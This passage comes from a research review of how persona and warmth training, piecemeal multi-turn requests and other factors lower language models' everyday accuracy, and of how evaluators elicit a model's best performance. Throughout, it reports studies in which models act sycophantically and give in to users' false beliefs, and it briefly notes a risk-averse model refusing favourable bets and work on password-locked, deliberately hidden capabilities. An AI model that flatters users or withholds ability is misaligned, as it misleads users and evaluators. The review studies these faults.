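Wang and colleagues interpret the differences between variants as effects of personality. They propose a "Suppression Advantage", in which weaker social traits help with complex reasoning. Their main example is the Technical Communicator, a variant trained on programming forums and code. But it scored below the original model in all seven groups of MMLU-Pro, so its advantage is only over the other variants.

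The proposal also fits poorly with their finding that extraversion, a social trait, correlated positively with MMLU-Pro scores, at 0.43 for science and mathematics. With about a dozen models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation is roughly −0.2 to 0.8. The original model had both the highest extraversion and the best score in this group, so it could account for much of the correlation if the calculation included it.

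The training texts also differed in subject, vocabulary and quality, any of which could change a score independently of personality. All the variants come from a single base model, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern may not hold for larger models or ones with different origins. The drops are good evidence that further training can lower benchmark scores, but they give little reason to think the resulting personality was the cause.

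### Evidence from larger models

Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) studied a 1.7-billion-parameter model and found no particular difference in capabilities when persona material was included in pretraining itself.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) provides the most useful evidence on larger models. It used twelve versions of the written character to train four models, the largest being Gemma-4-31B, to be cautious about risk. On MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of MMLU, every risk-averse model scored within noise of the model it was trained from. The small effects on knowledge tests are therefore less likely to be peculiar to very small models, although the largest open models have far more than 31 billion weights.

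As in SPACE, behaviour changed more than test scores did. The larger Gemma model became over-cautious and turned down some bets that were in its favour. A user who asked for advice on such a bet could get a worse answer than from the original model, even though the trained model's knowledge score had barely changed.

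## Does training a model to be warm make its everyday answers less accurate?

Training a model to be warm can make its everyday answers less accurate, but how much of the loss comes from the warmth itself is unclear. In one large experiment, five models trained on warmer versions of ordinary chatbot replies gave about seven more wrong answers per hundred questions, and about twelve more when the user was sad. A later experiment found similar losses after training on the same kind of conversations without added warmth. The models probably could still answer many of the questions they got wrong, though nobody has tested this directly.

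### Five models and four sets of questions

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly and had GPT-4o rewrite each of the 3,667 replies to sound like a caring friend while keeping its facts. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer.

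The researchers tested the original and warm models on 500 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 500 questions that invite a misconception (TruthfulQA), 500 medical exam questions (MedQA) and 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. They reworded the medical cases as messages a user might send, such as one beginning "My brother, a 15-year-old". The models replied in free text of up to 300 tokens, so their conversational habits could affect the scores. GPT-4o graded the replies.

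Warm models had higher error rates on every set, by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points in a regression that accounted for differences between models and tasks. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the average relative increase was about 60%.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested the questions with added sentences in which the user expressed a feeling, described their relationship with the model or stated a wrong answer as their own belief. These additions changed the accuracy gap between the warm and original models.

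| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| An emotion (average of sadness, anger and happiness) | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the abstract, the researchers give a much larger figure, an increase in error rates of 10 to 30 points. They don't tie this range to particular conditions, but none of their averages exceeds 12.1 points, so the upper part can only describe particular models, tasks or contexts. The average for plain questions is below the bottom of the range. In their press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) write that warm chatbots are "up to 30% less accurate". "Up to" shows that 30 is an extreme, but a percentage is easy to confuse with percentage points. A fall in accuracy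 from 80% to 50%, for example, is a loss of 30 points, or 37.5% of the original accuracy. For a question with nothing added, the best single estimate from this study is about 7 points.

### Length, refusals and cold training

Warm models wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters against 877 for the originals. Accuracy fell by 0.32 points for every 100 characters a reply was shorter, so the difference in length explains only about half a point. After adjusting for length, the effect of warm training was still 6.99 points. The adjustment is probably too small, because it uses total length, which includes sympathy as well as information. If a 734-character reply includes 150 characters of reassurance, only 584 are left for the answer.

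The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so weakened safeguards are an unlikely explanation. But the way unanswered questions were scored could affect the error rates. Ibrahim and colleagues left out replies in which a model declined to answer or said it didn't know, except on the disinformation questions, where they counted a refusal as correct. For example, an original model that answers 90 questions out of 100 and gets 72 right has an error rate of 20%. If warm training makes it willing to guess, it might answer all 100 and get 74 right, which would raise its error rate to 26% even though it had lost no knowledge.

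The most important control was cold training, in which the researchers fine-tuned Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. They were consistently lower than the warm models' error rates, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

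Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, according to an earlier version of their paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). This strengthens the control. If the first rewriting had lost or garbled some facts, the cold replies would probably have contained the same faults, yet the cold models did well.

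However, the cold replies were also more concise and direct, so the comparison can't fully separate the harm of warmth from the benefit of directness. For GPT-4o, the researchers also had to use a lower learning rate multiplier in cold training (0.1) than in warm training (0.25), which may have changed the model less. The two open models had the same settings in warm and cold training.

### The same kind of conversations without added warmth

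Shi and colleagues replied that the study needed another control, a model trained on the same conversations with their original replies. If that model also got worse, the conversations themselves would be the cause. They built a larger dataset of 15,870 conversations from the same source and made three versions. The no-tone version kept the original replies, the warm version made every reply warm, and the adaptive version matched the tone to the subject, for example direct for mathematics and warm for personal troubles. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version and tested them on 11 datasets.

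They also trained the models on a second, "task-aligned" dataset of 4,803 examples, drawn mostly from subjects the tests cover. The table gives changes from the original models in percentage points. MASK measures honesty under pressure to state falsehoods.

| Model | Training | GSM8K | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | MedQA | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No-tone conversations | −14 | −2 | −9 | −2 | −16 |
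| Llama 3.1 8B | Warm conversations | +2 | −6 | −9 | −3 | −8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Warm, task-aligned | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −23 |
| Qwen3 8B | No-tone conversations | +1 | −5 | −9 | −3 | +32 |
| Qwen3 8B | Warm conversations | −3 | −9 | −6 | −4 | +34 |
| Qwen3 8B | Warm, task-aligned | −4 | −3 | −2 | +2 | −9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | No-tone conversations | −27 | −14 | −3 | −10 | −26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Warm conversations | −23 | −5 | −2 | −9 | −11 |
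| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Warm, task-aligned | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −13 |

Both studies used TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA. In the Ibrahim study, errors on these sets rose by an average of 7.3 points. Shi and colleagues found a loss of similar size. Averaged over the same sets and the three models, warm conversations lowered scores by 5.9 points and no-tone conversations by 6.3, so adding warmth made no overall difference to the loss.

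The starkest contrast in the table is in arithmetic, where Llama lost 14 points after no-tone training and gained 2 after warm training. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the original Llama scored only 39%, probably because of the test's prompt and format.

Shi and colleagues attribute most of the losses to distribution shift, a mismatch between a model's training data and the tasks it later faces. The shared conversations are long exchanges on all kinds of subjects, while the tests mostly consist of single questions. One of Ibrahim and colleagues' sample replies fits this explanation. When asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, a warm Mistral model apologised for an earlier mix-up and told the user they were right, though the question mentioned no mix-up. It then named John Swinney, when the correct answer is Alex Salmond. The model seems to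 have replied as if it were in the middle of a conversation like those in its training data.

### Why the two controls disagree

Cold training did little harm and no-tone training did a lot, although neither added warmth. The two controls differ in at least four other ways.

**The replies.** The cold replies had been through GPT-4o twice, while the no-tone replies were old ChatGPT output, whose habit of apologizing may be especially relevant. To balance the types of conversation, Ibrahim and colleagues took a sixth of them from a "refusal" category, which they identified by searching for phrases such as "I apologize" and "I'm sorry". That search would also catch replies in which ChatGPT backed down after a user said it was wrong. Shi and colleagues followed the same procedure, and balancing raised the category's share of their data from 8% to 17%. An instruction to remove warmth would delete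 many of these apologies, but the no-tone version keeps them. This could explain much of the disagreement, though neither team tested it.

Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models on 1,617 conversations twice, while Shi and colleagues trained theirs on 15,870 once, at double the learning rate. Shi and colleagues' models therefore saw almost five times as much conversation, and this extra training may have done enough general harm to hide a smaller effect of tone.

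No model had both controls. The cold control used models with at least 32 billion parameters (OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4o's size, but it surely has more than 8 billion), and the no-tone control used only 8-billion-parameter models. Small models may lose accuracy after almost any fine-tuning of this kind.

Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, and required an exact match on TriviaQA. These formats give a warm model less room to soften or avoid a correct answer. The warm models were probably also tested with a minimal prompt that forbids emotional language, because the original Llama's scores on ten of the 11 datasets match its scores under that prompt. The warm models still scored higher than the originals for empathy in a counselling test, so the prompt didn't remove their persona completely.

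The results are compatible if small models lose accuracy from heavy training on these conversations in any tone, while larger models lose it mainly when the replies are warm. A better control would be to have GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a neutral tone without shortening them. Researchers could then train the same models on the warm, cold and neutral versions and grade their free-text answers.

### Warm training on the tasks themselves

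The task-aligned results show that a model can be trained to be warm without losing much accuracy. GPT-4o wrote warm answers to mathematics, medical, safety and counselling questions, among others, and training on these left most knowledge scores within a few points of the originals. However, Shi and colleagues didn't train a neutral model on this dataset. Training on medical and mathematics questions might have raised a neutral model's scores, in which case a warm model whose scores stayed the same would be less accurate than the neutral one.

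MASK is the clear exception. Its score fell in all three models after task-aligned warm training, by 23, 9 and 13 points. The test uses 125 prompts that press a model to state something false, such as a request for a persuasive article claiming that the 1969 moon landing was a hoax. It compares the response with the model's stated belief without that pressure.

The adaptive version of the dataset kept the same questions but matched the tone to the subject. Models trained on it scored 15, 29 and 7 points higher on MASK than the warm ones. The standard error of each difference is about 6 points, so the first two are unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the benefit may come from the adaptive data's firm corrections of users' mistakes, which teach disagreement as well as tone. MASK scores are also volatile. Qwen3's rose by more than 30 points after training on either no-tone or warm conversations.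 Even so, the consistent falls are a reason not to rule out harm from warmth. They probably reflect a greater tendency to write falsehoods more than a loss of knowledge, because Llama and DeepSeek kept their TruthfulQA scores.

Shi and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses instead of giving it examples to copy. They rewarded Qwen2.5 7B mainly for empathy, and its TriviaQA and MASK scores each fell by about 6 points, while most of its other scores barely changed. They did only one run, with no neutral comparison.

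### Warmth from a prompt

Prompting experiments avoid distribution shift because a prompt can't make a model forget anything. Ibrahim and colleagues put their warmth instructions into the system prompts of Llama 70B, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o. Accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than after fine-tuning. The largest drops came when users stated false beliefs, reaching 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama.

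Shi and colleagues gave the same instructions to Llama 3.1 8B and compared them with seven other prompts. The "guardrailed" prompt in the table allows warmth towards upset users but tells the model never to show support by agreeing with incorrect claims. Medical-o1 tests medical reasoning with free-text answers.

| Llama 3.1 8B's system prompt | TruthfulQA | MedQA | Medical-o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
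| Minimal, no emotional language | 74.3% | 55.0% | 43.4% |
| Warm in every reply | 57.9% | 42.6% | 21.7% |
| Guardrailed warmth | 79.9% | 61.4% | 45.0% |

The constant-warmth prompt halved the medical reasoning score and lowered the other two scores by more than 12 points. These losses are larger than any that warm fine-tuning caused on these tests in the same study, and they are clear cases of masking. The warm prompt's length is unlikely to be the cause, because the guardrailed prompt is also detailed.

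GPT-4o-mini was less affected. With the warm prompt, its MedQA score fell by 2.4 points and its Medical-o1 score rose slightly. It lost 11 points on TriviaQA, but exact-match scoring may have marked down chatty wording as well as wrong answers. Its arithmetic score fell steadily from 91.5% to 84.6% as the prompts became warmer, but was 90.4% with a prompt that reserved warmth for emotional subjects.

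Shi and colleagues conclude that distribution shift, not warmth, is the root cause of the losses. That is a reasonable reading of their conversation-training results, but their prompt results show that warmth can lower accuracy without any training.

Their results with emotional messages also differ from the earlier results on sadness. They tested original and task-aligned models on questions with added sentences expressing sadness, anger, happiness or desperation. The warm models were not consistently more affected than the originals. The original Llama lost the most on medical reasoning, falling from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed the user to crisis support instead of answering. The warm Llama, which had been trained on medical questions, fell by only 4 points.

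### Giving in to a user's mistake

Sycophancy lowers everyday accuracy, but ordinary benchmarks miss this because their questions rarely include the user's own wrong answer. Ibrahim and colleagues tested for it by adding statements such as "I think the answer is London" to a question about the capital of France. These additions raised error rates in both original and warm models, but more in the warm ones. When the user stated a wrong belief, the warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals. They already made about 7 points more when the user stated no belief, so only about 4 points of the gap come from a greater tendency to agree.

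The effect on typical performance depends on how often users state false beliefs. If one question in ten included one, the average gap would be about 7.8 points (0.9 × 7.4 + 0.1 × 11). Sycophancy would add only about 0.4 points to the average, but the harm would fall on the users who most needed correcting.

Shi and colleagues found that training models to be warm had little effect on sycophancy. However, they measured sycophancy with opinion questions on politics, philosophy and research, and the original Llama disagreed with the user's stated view only 3.7% of the time, so the test could hardly have detected an increase in that model.

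Other recent work supports a link between agreeableness and sycophancy, with exceptions. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) found that 9 of 13 models were more sycophantic when prompted to play more agreeable characters, but playing any character often made a model less sycophantic than it was by default. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found that a model's internal representations of warmth and sycophancy overlap. Steering the model away from sycophancy also made it less warm, even after the researchers mathematically separated the directions representing the two traits.

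Models that go along with a user's false assumption can often still identify the truth. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) took conversations in which a user's question assumed something false, and separately asked the model to choose between the true and false statements. Models chose the true statement more than 95% of the time, even for conversations in which they had accepted the false one on the first turn. Guessing between two options is right half the time, so a model that guesses whenever it can't tell which statement is true would need to identify the true one without guessing in about 90% of cases to score 95%.

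*FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that they were often sycophantic by default. A system prompt that put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it also made the models worse at reassuring users when they deserved it. These are ordinary commercial assistants, so the result doesn't show that warmth training caused their sycophancy.

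### The test that nobody has run

Two findings suggest that warm training mostly masks knowledge rather than removing it. First, the accuracy gap between warm and original models changes with the user's mood, from 5 points when the user is deferential to 12 when the user is sad. A fact missing from the weights should be missing in both cases, although a weakened memory might also be easier to disrupt. Second, Ibrahim and colleagues found their models' MMLU and GSM8K scores mostly unchanged, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that MMLU scores fell modestly in all four of their models after training on warm, calming replies. They also found that warm fine-tuning makes models worse at following a multiple-choice format, which may explain part of these drops.

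Even a stable MMLU score wouldn't prove that the ability is intact. MMLU tests different facts from TriviaQA and MedQA, and a model can recognise the right answer without having to recall it. To tell whether the knowledge was masked or damaged, researchers would have to elicit the warm models' best performance on the questions those models got wrong, and neither Ibrahim's nor Shi's group did so.

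Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, ran a similar test for sycophancy. They chose questions that a model answered correctly in two different wordings, then pressed it until it accepted a false answer. Afterward they asked the question again in identical words, changing only the preceding conversation. Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly in 16 of 46 cases with the whole argument in its context, and in 42 of 46 when a neutral exchange replaced the argument, so it still had the knowledge in at least 42 cases. The differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models in this test were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

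An equivalent test for warmth would go roughly as follows:

1. Ask the original model each question many times in free text, and keep the questions it almost always gets right.
2. Ask the warm model those questions many times at its default settings, and pick out the ones it often misses.
3. Ask the warm model the missed questions again, both at default settings and with elicitation, such as a prompt that puts accuracy before kindness, room for long reasoning, or brief fine-tuning on plain answers about unrelated subjects.
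4. Give the original model the same elicitation on the same questions.

Some of the misses in step 2 will be due to chance and would disappear on a second attempt even without elicitation, so the fresh default runs in step 3 are necessary. For questions where the user states a false belief, the researchers should also record whether the warm model is right when asked the same question without that belief. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses this comparison to separate models that yield under pressure from models that don't know the answer.

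Let W be the warm model's fresh default score on the missed questions, W* its score with elicitation, and O* the original model's score with the same elicitation. Then:

share of the loss recovered = (W* − W) / (O* − W)

Suppose W is 40%, W* is 84% and O* is 95%. Elicitation would then have recovered 44 of the 55 missing points, or 80%. The other 20% could be damage, or masked knowledge that the methods failed to reach. If a prompt alone recovered a large share, a developer could fix most of the problem by changing the system prompt. If even fine-tuning recovered little, the developer would probably have to retrain the persona on different data.

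## How far do everyday conversations fall below a model's best?

Models often score about a third lower when a user gives a request in pieces than when the same request arrives in one complete message. The loss varies a lot between tasks, and a few recent models show almost none in programming. A model's persona may contribute, but the studies that measured the loss didn't vary the persona, so its share is unknown.

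### One message or several

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split about 600 complete requests from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one arithmetic problem, the user first asks how much profit a friend made on a house. Later messages give the purchase price, the cost of repairs and the rise in value. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

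The researchers ran 15 models through more than 200,000 simulated conversations on six tasks. Each model received the original request, the request split into pieces and listed in one message, or the pieces over several turns. The table gives GPT-4.1's scores out of 100. The last column gives the drop in score from the original request to several turns, as a percentage of the original score.

| Task | Original request | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns | Loss |
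|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 | 25% |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 | 51% |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 | 34% |
| Arithmetic problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 | 23% |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 | 48% |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 | 50% |

GPT-4.1's average relative loss was 38%, close to the 39% average for all 15 models. Its average score fell 27 points, from 76 to 49. Rewording the requests explains little of the drop, because models kept about 95% of their original scores when they got all the pieces in one message. The scoring also favoured the longer conversations, since a model could offer an answer on every turn and only its best one counted.

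The missing ability is masked, not damaged, because it returns when the user sends everything at once.

### Aptitude and unreliability

A lower average could mean that a model's good runs got worse or that they became rarer. To tell these apart, Laban and colleagues ran each request ten times per condition and calculated two measures:

- **Aptitude** is the 90th percentile of the scores, a level that the model reaches in roughly its best tenth of runs.
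- **Unreliability** is the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile.

Suppose ten runs score 20, 40, 50, 60, 60, 70, 80, 90, 90 and 100. The mean is 66. By the nearest-rank rule, the 90th percentile is the ninth score from the bottom (90) and the 10th percentile is the lowest score (20), so aptitude is 90 and unreliability is 90 − 20 = 70. Another common rule, which interpolates between neighbouring scores, gives an aptitude of 91 and an unreliability of 53. With only ten runs, the choice of rule can change unreliability considerably.

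On average, the models' aptitude fell by 16% and their unreliability rose by 112% when the request came in pieces. GPT-4.1's aptitude fell from 82 to 71, while its unreliability rose from 14 to 47. Laban and colleagues conclude that the models mainly became less reliable, with only a minor loss of aptitude.

The contrast is probably less sharp than these figures suggest. Four of the six tasks have answers that are either right or wrong. On such a task, a model that succeeds in eight of ten runs and one that succeeds in two both have an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. Aptitude can therefore stay the same while the usual result changes from success to failure. But even occasional success is informative, because a model is unlikely to write a working program by luck.

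Aptitude also differs from maximal performance (M), because a user who has one conversation can't pick the best of ten. The average score on complete requests is a better lower bound on M, since a user who knows all the details can send them together. If ordinary use looked like the simulated conversations, GPT-4.1's performance gap would be at least 27 points.

### How a conversation goes wrong

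In an earlier version of the paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) looked for causes in the transcripts. Programming and arithmetic conversations scored 31 on average when the model first offered an answer in the first fifth of the exchange, and 64 when it waited until the last fifth. A model that answers early has to guess the missing details, and it often keeps those guesses after the user supplies the real ones. Even when the programs from these conversations were correct, they were 27% longer than correct programs written from a complete request.

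Models also made less use of documents from the middle of the conversation. When they had to summarise all the documents they had received over eight turns, 20% of their citations were to documents from the last turn, compared with 8% for the second or third.

These are correlations, and some requests may invite both early answers and mistakes. The researchers' interventions are stronger evidence:

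- Restating the whole request in a final message recovered about half of the loss, 52% for GPT-4o and 44% for GPT-4o-mini. Since the model then had every detail in front of it, the earlier exchange must have been doing some of the harm.
- Setting the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability on complete requests from 17.8 to 2.8. In conversations it stayed at about 30, because one different word early on can send the rest of the exchange in another direction.
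- A system prompt with a warning that the user would probably reveal details gradually raised scores by only about 1%.

### Newer models

Laban's team later tested models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, reused 414 of the original requests from four of the tasks. The eight models they tested averaged 91.7% when the complete request came in one message and 55.4% when it was spread over several turns. This is a relative loss of about 40%, but the scoring was stricter than in the original study because only the model's final response counted. The table shows three of the newer models, with the one-message score first and the several-turn score second.

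| Model | Arithmetic | Code | Database | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95 → 77 | 96 → 93 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95 → 65 | 97 → 88 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97 → 73 | 99 → 99 | 99 → 42 | 98 → 38 |

In the database test, five of the eight models, from the open Gemma 4 26B to Claude Sonnet 5, got 45 or 46 of the 107 queries right over several turns. Models that differ this much in strength would not normally score so closely, so something in the test may be limiting their scores. For example, a query that returns one unrequested column might count as wrong. The programming scores are probably a better guide to how much newer models have improved.

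Even in programming, the improvement was fragile. When Chen and colleagues added two user questions that clarified a requirement without changing it, Gemini 3.7 Flash's score fell from 99% to 68%, and Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 88% to 58%. In another condition, the user suggested a change and then rejected it, which lowered the eight-model average across all tasks from 55.4% to 47.4%. When this caused a new error, the model's answer contained the rejected suggestion about 60% of the time.

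Chen and colleagues also trained four open models to respond to a request given in pieces as they would to the complete request. Each model's training targets came from a frozen copy of itself that saw the complete request. Average accuracy across the conversation conditions rose from 40.3% to 51.1%. Because each model learned from its own predictions, the gain is good evidence that the models already had much of the ability they were failing to use.

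Other tests found smaller losses. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) simulated users who revealed details, revised them and switched tasks, twice each. GPT 5.5 fell from 99% to 80.5% on arithmetic and from 80% to 71% on database queries. On 50 real software repairs it fell from 86% to 80%, a difference of only three repairs. Three other models scored zero on the repairs, but this is weak evidence about their programming ability, because agents such as GPT 5.1 used up their allowance of 100 tool calls per turn.

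In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) gave ten models factual questions that required combining several facts. Splitting the questions across turns lowered answer quality by 17% when the models answered from memory. The loss was 11.7% when a search system retrieved documents for the models using everything the user had written so far.

The size of the loss depends heavily on the task. Laban and colleagues expect it to be largest when each new detail changes the whole answer, as in a database query. In a translation task, where each message added two more sentences to translate, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed no loss.

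### How closely the simulations match real use

Laban and colleagues cite a study in which annotators had to put complete benchmark questions to a chatbot in their own way, and gave the whole instruction only 34% of the time. If GPT-4.1's users did the same, and all their other conversations were like the simulated ones, its typical score would be 0.34 × 76 + 0.66 × 49, or about 58, and the gap would be 18 points instead of 27. This estimate is rough, because some users who left something out may have omitted just one minor detail, and others may never have supplied what was missing.

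Laban and colleagues think the simulations probably underestimate the problem, since the simulated user always supplies every detail in the end and never misunderstands or gives up. That is plausible, but real users, unlike the simulated one, can notice a wrong answer, say what is wrong with it, or start again. The net effect is hard to predict without observing real users.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) comes closer to real use by taking its questions from patients. It reports that GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on patients' first questions to 59.0 on their follow-ups, while GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. However, the follow-ups are different questions and may be harder, so the comparison can't show how much of the fall the conversation caused.

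In *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts and return the answers. They compared the answers with those the same models gave through a programming interface, where the model has no information about the user. Chat products may draw on stored memories or a person's search history, so the same prompt can get a different reply.

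Answers from real accounts varied more. When asked for company recommendations, the models named Tesla 93% of the time through the API and 35% in users' accounts. On one of two medical questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, users' accounts produced all four answer options, including wrong ones that never appeared in the offline tests.

Two questions are too few to show how far accuracy falls in everyday use, especially since the researchers chose ones the models already answered inconsistently. They therefore also tested 514 MMLU questions with simulated users, adding a user profile or past conversations to the prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower with every simulated user than in any offline run. The differences were modest, but comparable to the 3.7-point gap between first and fifth place on a public leaderboard.

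The researchers attribute the differences to personalisation. In the field test, the chat products' own system prompts, which may set a persona, could also have contributed. Separating the two effects would require testing fresh accounts with no history.

### The user's writing and judgement

How a person writes can also change a model's score. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite benchmark questions in the styles of 1,200 imagined users, such as a teenager or somebody who left school early. The models that answered the questions were not given personas.

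A second check removed rewrites that had lost information needed for the answer. Ten open models then attempted reading comprehension questions, common-sense questions and programming problems. Qwen3 32B solved 18% of the programming problems in the styles that worked best and 12% in those that worked worst, a drop of a third. Its common-sense score fell from 78% to 73%.

The styles that did worst often came from imagined people with little schooling and used simpler sentences and more expressions of uncertainty. On questions about a passage, the styles that hurt one model tended to hurt the others too, with a correlation of 0.84. On common-sense questions the correlation was only 0.07, so much of the difference between the best and worst styles could be noise. The rewrites also reflect a language model's idea of how a teenager writes, which may be a caricature.

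A user also has to judge which details matter and what to do with the reply. In an experiment by Bean and colleagues on medical decisions, chatbots working alone did far better than people using them. This kind of result measures the person and the chatbot together. If a patient never mentions a stiff neck, the chatbot may give the best possible reply to what it was told, and the patient may still make the wrong decision. To measure the model's own typical performance, an evaluator should score its replies separately from the user's final choice.

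### Reasoning effort

A model's default reasoning effort can also leave its everyday answers far below its best. In August 2025, Ethan Mollick noted that GPT-5 ranked first on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index at high effort, but at minimal effort it ranked below the older GPT-4.1 (recorded in Willison, 2025). ChatGPT switched between versions automatically, so users who didn't know to select the stronger one could get either, even within one conversation.

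Those rankings are now of historical interest, and they compare two extremes, not the default and the maximum. Defaults still matter because most people keep them, as most Claude Code users did when Anthropic lowered the product's default effort setting.

Extra reasoning doesn't necessarily help when a request arrives in pieces. Two reasoning models in the original experiment, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, kept 64% and 61% of their scores, about the same as the average model. Their replies were a third longer than those of the other models, which gave them more room to make assumptions. An evaluator who raises the effort setting but still sends the request in pieces may therefore see performance well below the model's best.

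### How much of the gap is persona?

The table sorts the causes by what the researchers changed. The figures come from different models and tasks, so they can't be added together or ranked.

| Cause | What changed | Example of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| User | The style of the question | Qwen3 32B solved 18% or 12% of programming problems |
| Context | The request came whole or in pieces | GPT-4.1 averaged 76 or 49 |
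| Chance | Nothing, apart from random sampling | GPT-4.1's good and bad runs on piecemeal requests differed by 47 points |
| Computation | High or minimal reasoning effort | GPT-5 ranked first or below GPT-4.1 |
| Persona | Training on warmer replies | Five models made about 7 more errors per 100 questions |

Only the last row comes from research that varied the model's persona, and even there the training conversations, rather than the persona, may have caused some of the errors. The experiments that best isolate persona change a line of the prompt or train matched versions of one model, but most of them ask single, complete questions. The studies of piecemeal requests test assistants in conversation but don't vary their persona.

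Persona could still matter in conversation, because persona training can change several of the habits that go with low scores. An eager assistant may answer at once when it should ask a question, and a talkative one may fill its replies with guesses. On five of the six tasks in the original experiment, the conversations with the shortest replies scored 10% to 50% higher than those with the longest. The short replies may not have caused the higher scores, since a conversation that has gone wrong may produce longer replies. In single questions, brevity made models worse at rejecting false premises, so a brief persona might raise one kind of everyday performance and lower another.

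Comparing an original model with its persona-trained version on both complete and piecemeal requests would show how much persona training changes the gap between the two scores. Suppose the original scores 90 on complete requests and 60 on piecemeal ones, while the persona-trained version scores 88 and 50. The gap grows from 30 points to 38, so the persona accounts for only 8 of the 38. If the persona instead led the model to ask for missing details before answering, its piecemeal score might rise to 70, and the gap would narrow to 18.

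## How do evaluators draw out a model's best performance?

Evaluators draw out a model's best performance by changing its input, the amount of computation it uses, the software it can use, or its weights. No single method works best on every model. In tests where researchers hid an ability and then tried to recover it, training on a few correct answers was usually the most dependable method, although good prompts sometimes beat it on multiple-choice questions. But training makes results harder to interpret, because it may teach the model an ability it didn't have.

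| Method | What the evaluator changes | Effect on a trained persona | What the method can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better prompts and worked examples | The text the model reads | Leaves it in place, but can push against it | Ability behind habits that instructions don't override |
| More reasoning | How much the model writes before answering | Leaves it in place | Correct reasoning that never reaches the reply |
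| Repeated sampling with a checker | The number of attempts | Leaves it in place | Answers the persona never gives, and tasks with no reliable check |
| Tools and agent software | What the model can look up, run or act on | Leaves it in place | Ability behind refusals or a habit of giving up early |
| Fine-tuning on task examples | The weights | Replaces its habits, at least on that task | Ability the examples don't call for |
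| A version trained without refusals | The weights | Replaces the part that refuses | Ability behind brevity, hedging and other habits |
| The base model | The stage of training | Bypasses it | Anything that post-training added |

### Prompts, worked examples and opening words

In few-shot prompting, the evaluator puts several worked examples, which are questions with correct answers, before the real question. This makes another correct answer a more likely continuation. In prefilling, the evaluator writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue, which can prevent a habitual opening. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 began its reply about 3 + 5 = 8 by calling the sum incorrect. It might have avoided the mistake if an evaluator had started the reply with the calculation.

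A prompt can also help a model too much. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt is unreasonable if it supplies the capability itself. For example, an evaluator testing whether a model can translate single French words may ask it to imitate a professional translator but may not paste in a French–English dictionary.

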